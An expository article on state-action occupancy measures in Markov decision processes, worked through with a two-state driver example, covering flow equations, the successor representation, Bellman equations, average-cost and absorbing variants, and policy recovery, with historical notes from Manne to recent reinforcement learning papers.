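# State-action occupancy measures in Markov decision processes

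## Markov decision processes and the counting of visits

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty, and a policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. For each state and each action available there, the state-action occupancy measure gives the expected share of time that an agent following a given policy spends in that state taking that action, with later steps counting for less. In a process with finitely many states and actions, the measure is a table of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Operations researchers have worked with such tables since about 1960, when they began to solve stock-keeping problems by linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy from rewards, has since adopted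 them.

### States, actions and policies

An MDP runs in time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …. At each step the agent, which may be a person, a firm or a program, is in a state s_t and takes an action a_t. It collects a reward r(s_t,a_t), and the process moves at random to the next state. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s. The initial distribution ρ(s) is the chance that the process starts in s.

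One example is a driver with two states, Road and Ditch. The driver can go slow or fast on the Road, and the only action in the Ditch is to climb.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | slow | 1 | Road |
| Road | fast | 2 | Road or Ditch, each with probability 0.5 |
| Ditch | climb | 0 | Road or Ditch, each with probability 0.5 |

The driver always starts on the Road, so ρ(Road) = 1.

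The "Markov" assumption is that the next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A driver who has failed nine times to climb out of a ditch therefore has the same chance on the tenth attempt as on the first. In practice, nine failures may point to a broken axle, and a modeller who wanted to account for this would have to include the number of failures in the state. The assumption therefore restricts how one describes a situation more than which situations one can describe, though the longer descriptions quickly become unwieldy.

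A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Such a policy is called stationary because it depends only on the current state and never changes. An example is "on the Road, drive fast with probability 0.3". The policy "drive fast until the first accident and slowly afterward" is not stationary, because a driver on the Road has to remember whether there has been an accident.

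Following a policy from the start produces a run, which is a sequence of states and actions. A driver who always goes fast might go into the Ditch on the first step, fail to climb out on the second, succeed on the third and drive on. The rewards for the first four steps are then 2, 0, 0 and 2. In another run of the same policy, the driver may stay on the Road for the first four steps and collect a total reward of 8.

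An endless run needs some way of adding up its rewards, since the plain total is infinite for every policy the driver could sensibly follow, and infinite totals rank nothing. The usual remedy is to multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to just below 1. With γ = 0.9, the value for the driver, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. They sum to 1/(1−γ) = 10, and the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total. The expected return of a policy is the average of the discounted sum over all the runs that the policy may produce:

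J(π) = (1−γ) E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t) ]

The factor 1−γ puts the return on the same scale as a single reward. With γ = 0.9, a driver who earns 1 at every step has a return of 1 rather than 10. Many authors omit the factor, but *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a paper on reward functions that only roughly capture their designers' aims, includes it.

### The definition and two ways to read it

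The occupancy measure applies the same weights to visits in place of rewards:

d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a)

The probability on the right is the chance, before the run begins, that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. Since a pair can occur at most once per step, this is also the expected number of visits to the pair at that step. Summing over steps with weights γ^t gives the expected discounted number of visits. The probabilities of all pairs sum to 1 at each step, and the weights sum to 1/(1−γ), so multiplying by 1−γ turns the counts into shares that sum to 1. Laidlaw and colleagues describe d(s,a) as the expected discounted number of times the agent is in the state and takes the action, which fits the unscaled sum slightly better than the scaled one.

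For the driver who always goes fast, the calculation takes two lines. At step 0 the driver is on the Road for certain. From then on the chance of being on the Road is 0.5 at every step, because driving fast and climbing both lead to the Road with probability 0.5. The later weights sum to 9, so

d(Road,fast) = 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 9) = 0.55

d(Ditch,climb) = 0.1 × (0.5 × 9) = 0.45

and d(Road,slow) = 0. The driver who always goes slow has d(Road,slow) = 1 and zeros elsewhere. It was luck that the probabilities settled after one step. In larger processes nobody sums the series term by term, since the entries also solve a small set of linear equations.

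The same numbers also have an interpretation without discounting. Suppose that after every step the process stops with probability 1−γ, regardless of what the agent has done. The driver has a one in ten chance of stopping after each step. The process reaches step t with probability γ^t and stops right after it with probability (1−γ)γ^t, which is the weight that the definition places on step t. Hence d(s,a) is the probability that (s,a) is the last pair seen before the process stops. Among many always-fast drivers stopped in this way, about 55% would be on the Road when they stopped and 45% in the Ditch. The average run would last ten steps, with 5.5 of them on the Road.

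Mathematicians use this reading to apply results about processes that end to discounted ones. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) credits Feinberg and an earlier paper by Piunovskiy with observing that every discounted MDP is a special case of an MDP that ends, with γ setting an external random "killing time". Under this reading, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the average run from ten steps to a hundred, and a behaviour that begins only at step 50 goes from having almost no weight in d to having substantial weight.

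### Return as a weighted sum

The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs, of the chance of the pair at that step times its reward. Substituting this into the formula for the return gives a double sum, over steps and over pairs. Because γ is below 1 and the rewards are finite in number, one may add in either order, and adding over the steps first leaves

J(π) = Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) × (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a) = Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) r(s,a)

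The normalised return is thus the average reward of a state-action pair drawn at random from d. It is the inner product of d and the rewards, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. For the driver who always goes fast, it is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 0 = 1.1, slightly more than the 1 for the driver who always goes slow.

The formula puts the effects of the dynamics and the policy in d and the rewards in r, whereas the original definition of return mixes them. Suppose climbing out of the Ditch turns out to be unpleasant and should earn −1. Without any new simulation, we can calculate that the always-fast return becomes 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, so going slow is now better. We can use the same d to evaluate any other quantity that assigns a number to each state and action, such as fuel use or noise. The formula also handles rewards that depend on the next state,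 if we replace them with their average over the possible next states.

The return is linear in d, and the tables that policies can produce are the solutions of linear equations, so finding a best policy becomes a linear program whose unknowns are the entries of d. A table of occupancies also determines a policy, so the solution gives a best policy. The formula does not cover properties of a run that cannot be written as a sum over steps, such as whether the driver ever visits the Ditch.

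### Why count pairs and not only states

Summing d(s,a) over the actions gives the state occupancy d(s), the share of time in each state. This is enough for some purposes, but a reward or a rule often depends on the action as well as the state. For example, suppose the driver on the Road can also drive slow with the lights off, which likewise earns 1 and stays on the Road. A driver who always uses the lights and a driver who never does have the same state occupancy, d(Road) = 1, and the same return. Only d(s,a) distinguishes them. If driving with the lights off saved some battery and earned 1.2 instead, their returns would differ too, so the state occupancy would not determine the return.

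In the original example, without the extra action, the share of fast driving can be inferred from the state occupancy, because only driving fast leads to the Ditch. But this inference requires the transition probabilities, and it fails when two actions in a state have the same effect on where the agent goes next.

The joint table can also express outright prohibitions. Each term in the definition of d(s,a) is a probability times a positive weight, so d(s,a) is zero exactly when the agent has no chance of taking a in s at any step. "Never drive without lights" is therefore the equation d(Road,dark) = 0, and "drive without lights at most 2% of the time" is an inequality on the same entry, where time is discounted.

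The policy alone does not give this information either. Knowing that a driver goes fast with probability 0.3 on the Road is not enough to work out how much time the driver will spend there. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing policies by their occupancy measures because two policies with similar actions may reach very different states.

### Other counts and other names

Several quantities closely related to d appear in the literature under overlapping names. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023), in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, define the occupancy measure broadly enough to include both discounted and undiscounted counts of visits. The smallest difference between definitions is scaling. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, leave out the factor 1−γ, so the always-fast driver has entries of 5.5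 and 4.5 in their units. This makes no substantive difference, but limits on cost have to use the same units as the measure. Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, study how many observations an agent needs to learn a good policy under such limits. They let each step cost between 0 and 1 and allow limits up to 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, a limit of 3 in their formulation is a limit of 0.3 on the normalised average.

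When a process has a true end, one can count all visits equally instead of discounting them. Piunovskiy and Zhang do this for processes with an absorbing state, or "cemetery", which the process never leaves and where it incurs no cost. They count only the visits before the process reaches the cemetery. Under some policies, the process may never reach it, or may take infinitely long on average, and the count is then infinite. The driver's process has no cemetery, so the undiscounted count on the Road is infinite even for the most careful policy.

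With a fixed number of steps, T, it is natural to use one table for each step, d_t(s,a) = Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a). Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, defines these frequencies before any others. Separate tables are necessary because the best action in a state may depend on how many steps remain. For example, a driver with one step left has nothing to lose by going fast. If the driver goes slow until the last step and then fast, a single table summed over the steps would not show when the driver went fast.

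The long-run average takes the average of the tables for the first T steps and lets T grow without limit. The starting state usually stops mattering. The always-fast driver spends half the time in each state and earns 1 per step on average, the same as the slow driver. The advantage of 0.1 that speed had under discounting came entirely from starting on the Road. Long-run averages have two complications that discounting avoids. First, the average may not converge. If a driver alternates between slow and fast stretches, each ten times as long as the last, the share of slow driving swings between roughly 0.91 and 0.09 forever. Kallenberg therefore works with the set of all limit points and notes that a stationary policy always has just one. Second, a share of zero no longer means that an action is never taken. A driver who goes fast only on the first step has a long-run share of fast driving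 equal to zero, whereas the discounted share is 0.1.

| Version | Formula | Entries sum to | Name and symbol elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised, discounted | d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a) | 1 | occupancy measure, μ (Laidlaw and colleagues) |
| Unnormalised, discounted | d(s,a) / (1−γ) | 1/(1−γ) | occupancy measure, η (Karwowski and colleagues) |
| Total count, undiscounted | Σ_t Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a) | expected length of the run, possibly infinite | occupation measure, M (Piunovskiy and Zhang) |
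| Finite horizon | d_t(s,a) = Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a), for each t | 1 at each step | action-state frequency, x(t) (Kallenberg) |
| Long-run average | limit of (1/T) Σ_{t<T} Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a) | 1 | state-action frequency, x (Kallenberg) |

Each of these counts corresponds to a different way of adding up rewards. Borkar (1988), in *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes*, made this correspondence systematic. He defined separate occupation measures for discounted cost, for cost over a finite horizon and for cost up to the moment of leaving some region. In each case, the expected cost is an integral against the measure, which in a finite process is a weighted sum like the one above. His setting also explains the word "measure", which in probability theory means a rule that assigns a size to sets. With infinitely many states, d can no longer be written as a list of entries and becomes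 a measure in that sense.

### From inventory control to reinforcement learning

The joint probability of a state and an action entered the subject as a computational tool. In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, Manne (1959) set out to turn a sequential decision problem into a linear program. He described his essential idea as giving the unknowns two subscripts, so that x_ij is the joint probability of state i and decision j. The established method was Bellman's functional equation, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. The published version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (Manne, 1960), used an example from inventory control and made only modest claims about the computational gain, but Manne found the close link between two traditionally separate fields interesting in any case.

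Wolfe and Dantzig (1959) also worked on this problem in *Linear Programming in a Markov Chain*, a RAND Corporation report. They took the stock level of an item as the state and computed the long-run expected cost by weighting the cost of each change of level by its long-run probability. They credited the linear program to Manne, to d'Epenoux and to Oliver. Manne's formulation concerned long-run averages. D'Epenoux formulated the discounted case in a 1960 paper in French on production and storage, which Piunovskiy and Zhang call perhaps the first of its kind. His later paper in English, *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*, combined dynamic and linear programming for the same sort of model.

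Derman (1962) showed that linear programs yield the optimal rules for several problems of controlling a system with finitely many states and decisions. His 1970 book, *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*, includes a chapter on state-action frequencies and problems with constraints, which Kallenberg regards as the starting point for the study of constrained MDPs. Derman also wrote in the book that, for processes that can settle into several separate groups of states, nobody had published a satisfactory treatment of the linear program whose unknowns are the frequencies. Kallenberg, then a new doctoral student in Leiden, worked on this problem with his supervisor Hordijk, and they published a solution in 1979.

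Borkar's work from 1988 onwards shifted the emphasis from solving particular programs to studying the whole set of measures that policies can produce. Borkar explains in a later survey, *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes*, that this turns a problem that unfolds in time into a static problem over a convex set, to which the general theory of such problems applies. Bhatt and Borkar (1996) extended the method to very general state spaces in *Occupation measures for controlled Markov processes* and characterised the measures as solutions of a linear equation. Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) uses occupation measures to treat both discounted and average cost, and is now the reference that most people in machine learning cite. Jiang and Ye say that it introduced constrained MDPs, but Derman's chapter is 29 years older.

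In reinforcement learning the transition probabilities are usually unknown, so the agent has to estimate occupancies from experience or control them indirectly. The occupancy measure still has uses there that have little to do with linear programming. Laidlaw and colleagues cite Ho and Ermon's 2016 imitation-learning algorithm, which trains a policy until its occupancy measure matches that of a demonstrator. They also cite work on exploration, begun by Hazan and others in 2019, which aims to spread the occupancy as evenly as possible over the states. They themselves propose penalising a policy for moving its occupancy measure away from that of a trusted policy.

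## Deriving the occupancy measure from the transition probabilities

The occupancy measure d(s,a) is defined as an infinite sum over time steps, but it also solves a finite set of linear equations, one for each state, whose coefficients come from the transition probabilities. In these flow equations, the occupancy of each state equals the amount that starts there plus the amount that arrives from earlier steps.

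### The flow equations

Take any state s′ and any step t+1. To be in s′ at that step, the agent must have been in some state s at step t, taken some action a there, and then moved to s′. Adding up the probabilities of all these routes gives

Pr(s_{t+1}=s′) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a)

The derivation needs the Markov assumption only here, to apply the same probability P(s′|s,a) to every run that reaches the pair (s,a), at whatever step. Without the assumption, the chance of moving from s to s′ could also depend on everything that happened before step t.

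Now multiply both sides by (1−γ)γ^{t+1} and sum over t = 0, 1, 2, …:

(1−γ) Σ_t γ^{t+1} Pr(s_{t+1}=s′) = γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) × (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a)

On the right, P(s′|s,a) comes out of the sum over time because it is the same at every step, and the expression after the multiplication sign is d(s,a). The left side is almost the state occupancy of s′, except that the sum begins at step 1. The missing term for step 0 is (1−γ)ρ(s′), and adding it to both sides gives the flow equation for s′:

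Σ_a d(s′,a) = (1−γ)ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) d(s,a)

To picture the terms, suppose that after every step a randomly chosen tenth of a fleet of drivers retires and an equal number of new drivers start on the Road. Once the share of the fleet in each state stops changing, the drivers in s′ are new drivers who start there, who make up (1−γ)ρ(s′) of the fleet, and surviving drivers who have just moved there. The survivors are a fraction γ of the fleet. Before the move they were spread over the state-action pairs according to d, and P(s′|s,a) is the fraction of those at (s,a) who go to s′.

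If the odds of climbing out of the Ditch fell after nine failures, the fraction of drivers moving from Ditch to Road would change from step to step, and no single coefficient could multiply d(Ditch,climb). The policy, however, can depend on the past, because the derivation of the flow equations makes no assumption about how the agent chose a. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning, accordingly lets a policy depend on the whole history and requires only the transitions to be Markov.

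Any table d that satisfies the flow equations is normalised, provided that γ is below 1. The initial probabilities sum to 1, and so do the transition probabilities out of each state-action pair, so adding the flow equations over all states s′ gives Σd = (1−γ) + γΣd, and hence Σd = 1.

The driver has two states and therefore two equations:

d(Road,slow) + d(Road,fast) = 0.1 + 0.9 × [d(Road,slow) + 0.5 d(Road,fast) + 0.5 d(Ditch,climb)]

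d(Ditch,climb) = 0.9 × [0.5 d(Road,fast) + 0.5 d(Ditch,climb)]

Both of the driver's deterministic policies, which pick one action for certain in each state, satisfy them.

| Policy | d for (slow, fast, climb) | Road equation | Ditch equation | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | (1, 0, 0) | 1 = 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 | 0 = 0.9 × 0 | 1 |
| Always fast | (0, 0.55, 0.45) | 0.55 = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.275 + 0.225) | 0.45 = 0.9 × (0.275 + 0.225) | 1.1 |

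There are three unknowns and only two equations, so many other tables also satisfy the equations. The remaining degree of freedom is the driver's choice between slow and fast on the Road, and every non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of some policy.

### Solving for a fixed policy

A stationary policy removes that freedom, because it fixes d(s,a) = d(s)π(a|s). Only the state occupancies remain unknown, and there is one equation for each. Let P_π be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is Σ_a π(a|s)P(s′|s,a), the chance of going from s to s′ under the policy. Each row describes the ways out of a state and sums to 1. The flow equations add up the ways into a state, which are in the columns, so they involve the transpose of the matrix:

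d = (1−γ)ρ + γP_π^T d

Here d and ρ are column vectors over the states. Collecting the terms in d and inverting gives

d = (1−γ)(I − γP_π^T)^{-1} ρ

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1. If it did not, some non-zero vector x would satisfy x = γP_π^T x. But multiplying by P_π^T only moves quantities between states. It cannot increase the sum of their absolute values, and multiplying by γ then shrinks that sum. A non-zero vector cannot equal something smaller than itself, so no such x exists.

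For the driver who always goes fast, every entry of P_π is 0.5. The matrix I − 0.9P_π^T has 0.55 on the diagonal and −0.45 elsewhere, and its inverse has 5.5 on the diagonal and 4.5 elsewhere. Since the driver starts on the Road, the state occupancy is 0.1 times the first column of the inverse, which gives 0.55 for the Road and 0.45 for the Ditch.

The inverse also has a power series, which Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, give under its usual name, the Neumann series:

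(I − γP_π^T)^{-1} = I + γP_π^T + (γP_π^T)² + (γP_π^T)³ + …

To verify the series expansion, we multiply the sum of its first n terms by I − γP_π^T. The product is I − (γP_π^T)^n, which converges to I as n grows. The vector ρ holds the state probabilities at step 0, and (P_π^T)^t ρ holds those at step t. Applying the series to ρ and multiplying by 1−γ therefore gives the definition of the occupancy measure.

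For the always-fast driver, step 0 contributes 0.1 to the Road and nothing to the Ditch. Step 1 contributes 0.045 to each, step 2 contributes 0.0405 to each, and so on.

| Steps included | Road so far | Ditch so far | Weight still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.045 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 0.186 | 0.086 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.222 | 0.122 | 0.656 |
| 10 | 0.376 | 0.276 | 0.349 |
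| 50 | 0.547 | 0.447 | 0.005 |
| all | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0 |

Stopping the series after n steps omits exactly γ^n of the total weight, whatever the process or policy. Reducing the omitted weight to below 1% takes 44 steps with γ = 0.9 and 459 with γ = 0.99, which is one reason to solve the equations rather than sum the series.

The same method works for randomised policies. For the driver who goes fast with probability 0.3, the Ditch equation becomes d(Ditch) = 0.9 × [0.15 d(Road) + 0.5 d(Ditch)]. Since the two shares sum to 1, d(Road) is about 0.80 and d(Ditch) is about 0.20, so fast driving takes up about 0.24 of the time. Although the equations are linear in d, d is not linear in the policy. Doubling the probability to 0.6 raises the share of fast driving only to about 0.40, because the driver is then on the Road less often.

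### The successor representation

The matrix (I − γP_π)^{-1}, without the transpose, is known in reinforcement learning as the successor representation. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Dayan (1993) and connects it with the fundamental matrix that Kemeny and Snell used for Markov chains. The fundamental matrix gives the expected number of visits to each state before a chain ends, and discounting by γ is equivalent to ending the chain with probability 1 − γ at each step.

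The entry M(s,s′) of the successor representation M is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the process starts in s. For the driver who always goes slow, the row for Road is (10, 0) and the row for Ditch is roughly (8.18, 1.82). Each row sums to 1/(1−γ) = 10. A slow driver who starts in the Ditch spends fewer than two discounted steps there on average and never returns after leaving.

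The occupancy measure is the average of these rows, weighted by the initial distribution and multiplied by 1−γ. *SR-Reward* (2025) derives this, without the scaling, by splitting the probability of each state at each step according to where the run began. A new initial distribution therefore requires no new inversion. If the slow driver starts in the Ditch one time in five, the Road's share is 0.1 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8.18), or about 0.96.

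A new policy, however, requires a new matrix. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, describes the successor representation as a compilation of the transition matrix under one policy, and gives the example of an agent trying to reach a goal. Under a random policy, the expected discounted number of visits is 5.97 for a state near the agent and 0.16 for one further away. The more distant state is on the shortest path to the goal, and its figure rises to 0.66 under the optimal policy.

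The same construction works for state-action pairs, with one row and one column for each pair. Milosevic and Scherf define the matrix in this form, but the starting pair comes first in their definition and second in the formula that turns the matrix into an occupancy measure.

### Bellman's equation for values

The better-known equation of the subject is Bellman's, which concerns values. The value v(s) of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from s onwards, here without the factor 1−γ. For a fixed policy, it equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

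v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

In matrix form this is v = r_π + γP_π v, where r_π(s) is the average reward in s under the policy. The solution is v = (I − γP_π)^{-1} r_π, which is the successor representation applied to the rewards. RL Theory's notes prove that the solution is unique by showing that applying the right-hand side to two different guesses for v reduces their largest difference in any state to at most γ times what it was.

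The flow equation computes a state's occupancy from the states that lead to it, carrying the initial distribution forward through the transition probabilities. Bellman's equation uses the same probabilities to carry rewards backward, since a state's value depends on the states that follow it. The successor matrix contains both occupancies and values. As *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) points out, each row gives the discounted visits from one starting state, and each column is the value function for a reward of 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else.

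Both calculations must give the same return, since

J(π) = (1−γ) ρ^T (I − γP_π)^{-1} r_π

and it makes no difference whether one multiplies the first three factors together first, which gives d^T, or the last two, which gives v. For the always-fast driver, Bellman's equations are

v(Road) = 2 + 0.45 v(Road) + 0.45 v(Ditch)

v(Ditch) = 0.45 v(Road) + 0.45 v(Ditch)

Their solution is v(Road) = 11 and v(Ditch) = 9. The driver starts on the Road, so the normalised return is 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, as before. For the always-slow driver, v(Road) = 1 + 0.9 v(Road), so v(Road) = 10 and the normalised return is 1.

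The equation for v is more convenient when the starting point varies, because v can be used to evaluate the policy from any start. For example, a fast driver who starts in the Ditch one time in five has a return of 0.1 × (0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 9) = 1.06. If the reward or cost varies instead, d is more convenient, since the same table of d can be used to evaluate a reward and several limits on behaviour. The two equations later appear in linear programming as a pair of dual problems.

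### Finite horizons and long-run averages

When the process lasts a fixed number of steps, the first line of the derivation is already the flow equation. There is nothing to discount or sum, and the tables for successive steps satisfy

Σ_a d_0(s,a) = ρ(s)

Σ_a d_{t+1}(s′,a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) d_t(s,a)

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) uses this form and also lets the transition probabilities differ from step to step. This adds no difficulty, because each step has its own equation and no coefficient has to be factored out of a sum over time. For a driver who has three steps and goes slow, slow and then fast, the tables for (slow, fast, climb) are (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). For a driver who goes fast throughout, they are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). Both drivers earn a total of 4.

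The long-run average has a single table again. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, state its equations as

Σ_a d(s′,a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) d(s,a), with Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) = 1

This is the discounted flow equation with γ = 1. The initial distribution drops out because its coefficient, 1−γ, is zero. The constraint that the entries sum to 1 must now be stated separately, because any multiple of a solution to the flow equation also solves it. The equations imply that the always-fast driver spends half the time in each state.

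### What goes wrong when γ reaches 1

The matrix solution fails at γ = 1 because I − P_π^T has no inverse. Each of its columns sums to zero. The power series applied to ρ also diverges, because the entries of each term sum to 1. The scaled occupancies can still approach a limit as γ approaches 1. For the always-fast driver, d(Road) = 1 − 0.5γ, which is 0.55 at γ = 0.9, 0.505 at γ = 0.99 and 0.5 in the limit.

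In a process with finitely many states, this limit exists for every stationary policy and equals the long-run average. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) obtains the average directly, from the fact that the mean of the first n powers of a transition matrix always converges. However, the average-cost flow equations may not determine this average uniquely. Suppose the Ditch were so deep that climbing never succeeded. A driver who starts on the Road and always goes slow would stay on the Road forever. But under this policy no driver moves between the two states, so the equations reduce to d(Road) = d(Road) and d(Ditch) = d(Ditch). A table with half the time in the Ditch satisfies them, and so does the correct table, with all the time on the Road. The discounted equation does not have this problem, because it includes the driver's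 starting state.

The usual remedy is to assume that the MDP is unichain, which means that under every deterministic stationary policy there is exactly one group of states that the process keeps revisiting and never leaves, possibly along with some states that it eventually abandons. Atia, Beckus and colleagues (2020), in *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*, note that the equations for the long-run shares under a policy have a unique solution exactly when there is only one such group of states. The shares then don't depend on the initial distribution. The original driver's process is unichain because a slow driver who starts in the Ditch eventually gets out and never returns, while a fast driver keeps visiting both states. If the Ditch is inescapable, the process is not unichain. Atia and colleagues call such a process multichain, but *Policy Gradient Algorithms in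 Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) applies the word to every MDP, including unichain ones.

The unichain condition does not guarantee that the probabilities of the states converge to their long-run values. For example, a process that alternates between two states forever has a single group of states and a long-run share of 0.5 for each, but the probability of being in the first state keeps switching between 1 and 0. Singh and colleagues write that these probabilities converge at a geometric rate in a unichain MDP, but this also requires that the process is not periodic. The long-run average and its flow equations do not need that condition.

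Absorbing models, in which only the visits before the final state count, offer another way to do without discounting. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, require the expected time to reach the final state to be finite under every policy. The counts then sum to that expected time, and outside the final state they satisfy

Σ_a d(s′,a) = ρ(s′) + Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) d(s,a)

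Suppose a failed climb sends the car to the scrapyard, where the process ends. For the always-fast driver, d(Road) = 1 + 0.5 d(Road) + 0.5 d(Ditch) and d(Ditch) = 0.5 d(Road). Solving these gives an average of four visits to the Road and two to the Ditch, so a run lasts six steps on average. But the always-slow driver never reaches the scrapyard, and the Road equation becomes d(Road) = 1 + d(Road), which has no solution. The process therefore fails the condition, even though the always-fast policy causes no problem. Discounting would fix this by giving every step some chance of ending the run.

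Even in a model that meets the condition, the equations can have solutions that are not occupancy measures. Suppose we add a loop of road that no driver can enter or leave. If K is the number of visits to the loop, its absorbing equation is K = K, which any K satisfies, although no policy produces any visits. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau call such solutions phantom measures and construct an example with two states that lead only to each other. They prove that every solution is an occupancy measure plus some circulation of this kind, which the process never visits. In a finite absorbing model, deleting the states that no policy can reach removes these extra solutions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loop's equation would be K = 0.9K, so K would have to be zero.

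## Recovering a policy from an occupancy measure

Every policy's occupancy measure solves the flow equations. The converse also holds: every non-negative table d that solves them is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. In any state with d(s) > 0, that policy is

π(a|s) = d(s,a) / d(s)

This is the conditional probability of the action given the state, for a pair drawn at random from d.

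For example, the table (0.60, 0.22, 0.18) for (slow, fast, climb) solves both of the driver's equations, because 0.82 = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 and 0.18 = 0.9 × 0.2. The driver spends 0.82 of the total time on the Road and 0.22 of the total time driving fast on it, so the policy's probability of driving fast on the Road is 0.22/0.82 = 11/41, or about 0.27. Scaling the whole table doesn't change this ratio. Karwowski and colleagues print the formula with an extra factor of 1−γ, which must be a slip, since the driver's action probabilities in each state would then sum to 0.1.

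### Why the recovered policy has the right occupancy

A policy built from d has an occupancy measure of its own, and the proof has to show that this measure is d. By construction, d(s,a) = d(s)π(a|s) for every pair. In states where d(s) = 0 both sides are zero, whatever π does there. Substituting this into the flow equations gives

d(s′) = (1−γ)ρ(s′) + γ Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s)P(s′|s,a)

The inner sum is the probability of going from s to s′ under π, so in matrix form the equation is d = (1−γ)ρ + γP_π^T d. The state occupancy of π satisfies the same equation. Since I − γP_π^T is invertible for γ < 1, the equation has only one solution, so the two state occupancies are equal. Multiplying both by π(a|s) shows that the two tables agree in every entry.

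Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, give this proof with one equation per state-action pair instead of one per state. Their system has a unique solution because the absolute value of each diagonal entry of the matrix is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its column. The result is older, and *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites it as Theorem 6.9.1 of Puterman's textbook on MDPs.

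The uniqueness step can fail for long-run averages. If the Ditch is inescapable, the average-reward equations have a solution that puts half the time in the Ditch. Recovering a policy from this solution by division gives "always slow", which never reaches the Ditch from the Road, so the solution is not that policy's occupancy measure when it starts on the Road. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) extends the recovery to averages by assuming that each policy has exactly one stationary distribution.

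### States that the policy never visits

Suppose the driver in the Ditch can also call a tow truck, which always puts the car back on the Road. A driver who starts on the Road and always goes slow never reaches the Ditch, so both Ditch entries are zero and the formula gives 0/0 there. The occupancy measure is the same whether the driver's policy in the Ditch is to climb, call the truck or toss a coin between them. The measure therefore determines the policy only in the states that the agent visits.

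Müller and Montúfar give two conditions, either of which makes the correspondence between stationary policies and occupancy measures one-to-one everywhere. The first is that γ is below 1 and every state has a positive starting probability ρ(s). Then d(s) is also positive, because it is at least (1−γ)ρ(s). The second is that γ is above 0 and every transition probability is positive.

The gap does not affect the return if the transition probabilities are right. If the slow driver skids off the Road even though this has zero probability in the model, the table does not specify what to do next. A program that computes policies from occupancies needs another rule for choosing actions in states with zero occupancy.

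### Policies with a memory

A policy that depends on the past, such as driving fast until the first accident and slowly afterward, also has an occupancy measure. The chance that no accident has happened by step t is 0.5^t, so the share of fast driving is 0.1/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.18. The Ditch equation then gives a share of about 0.15 for climbing, which leaves 0.67 for slow driving.

These numbers solve the flow equations, because the derivation of those equations does not depend on how the agent chooses actions. By the converse, they are also the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, which goes fast with probability 0.18/0.85, or about 0.21, on every visit to the Road. The same argument works for any policy in a finite discounted MDP, because the measure of a history-dependent policy solves the flow equations and every solution is the measure of a stationary policy. An agent that can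 see the current state therefore cannot achieve a higher expected return by remembering the past. The two drivers' runs still differ, since only the stationary driver can have a second accident.

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) states the theorem for "Markovian" policies, meaning stationary ones, and points out that the equivalent policy depends on the discount factor. For the driver who slows down after an accident, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the equivalent policy's probability of going fast from 0.21 to 0.02, because the early fast stretch then has much less of the total weight.

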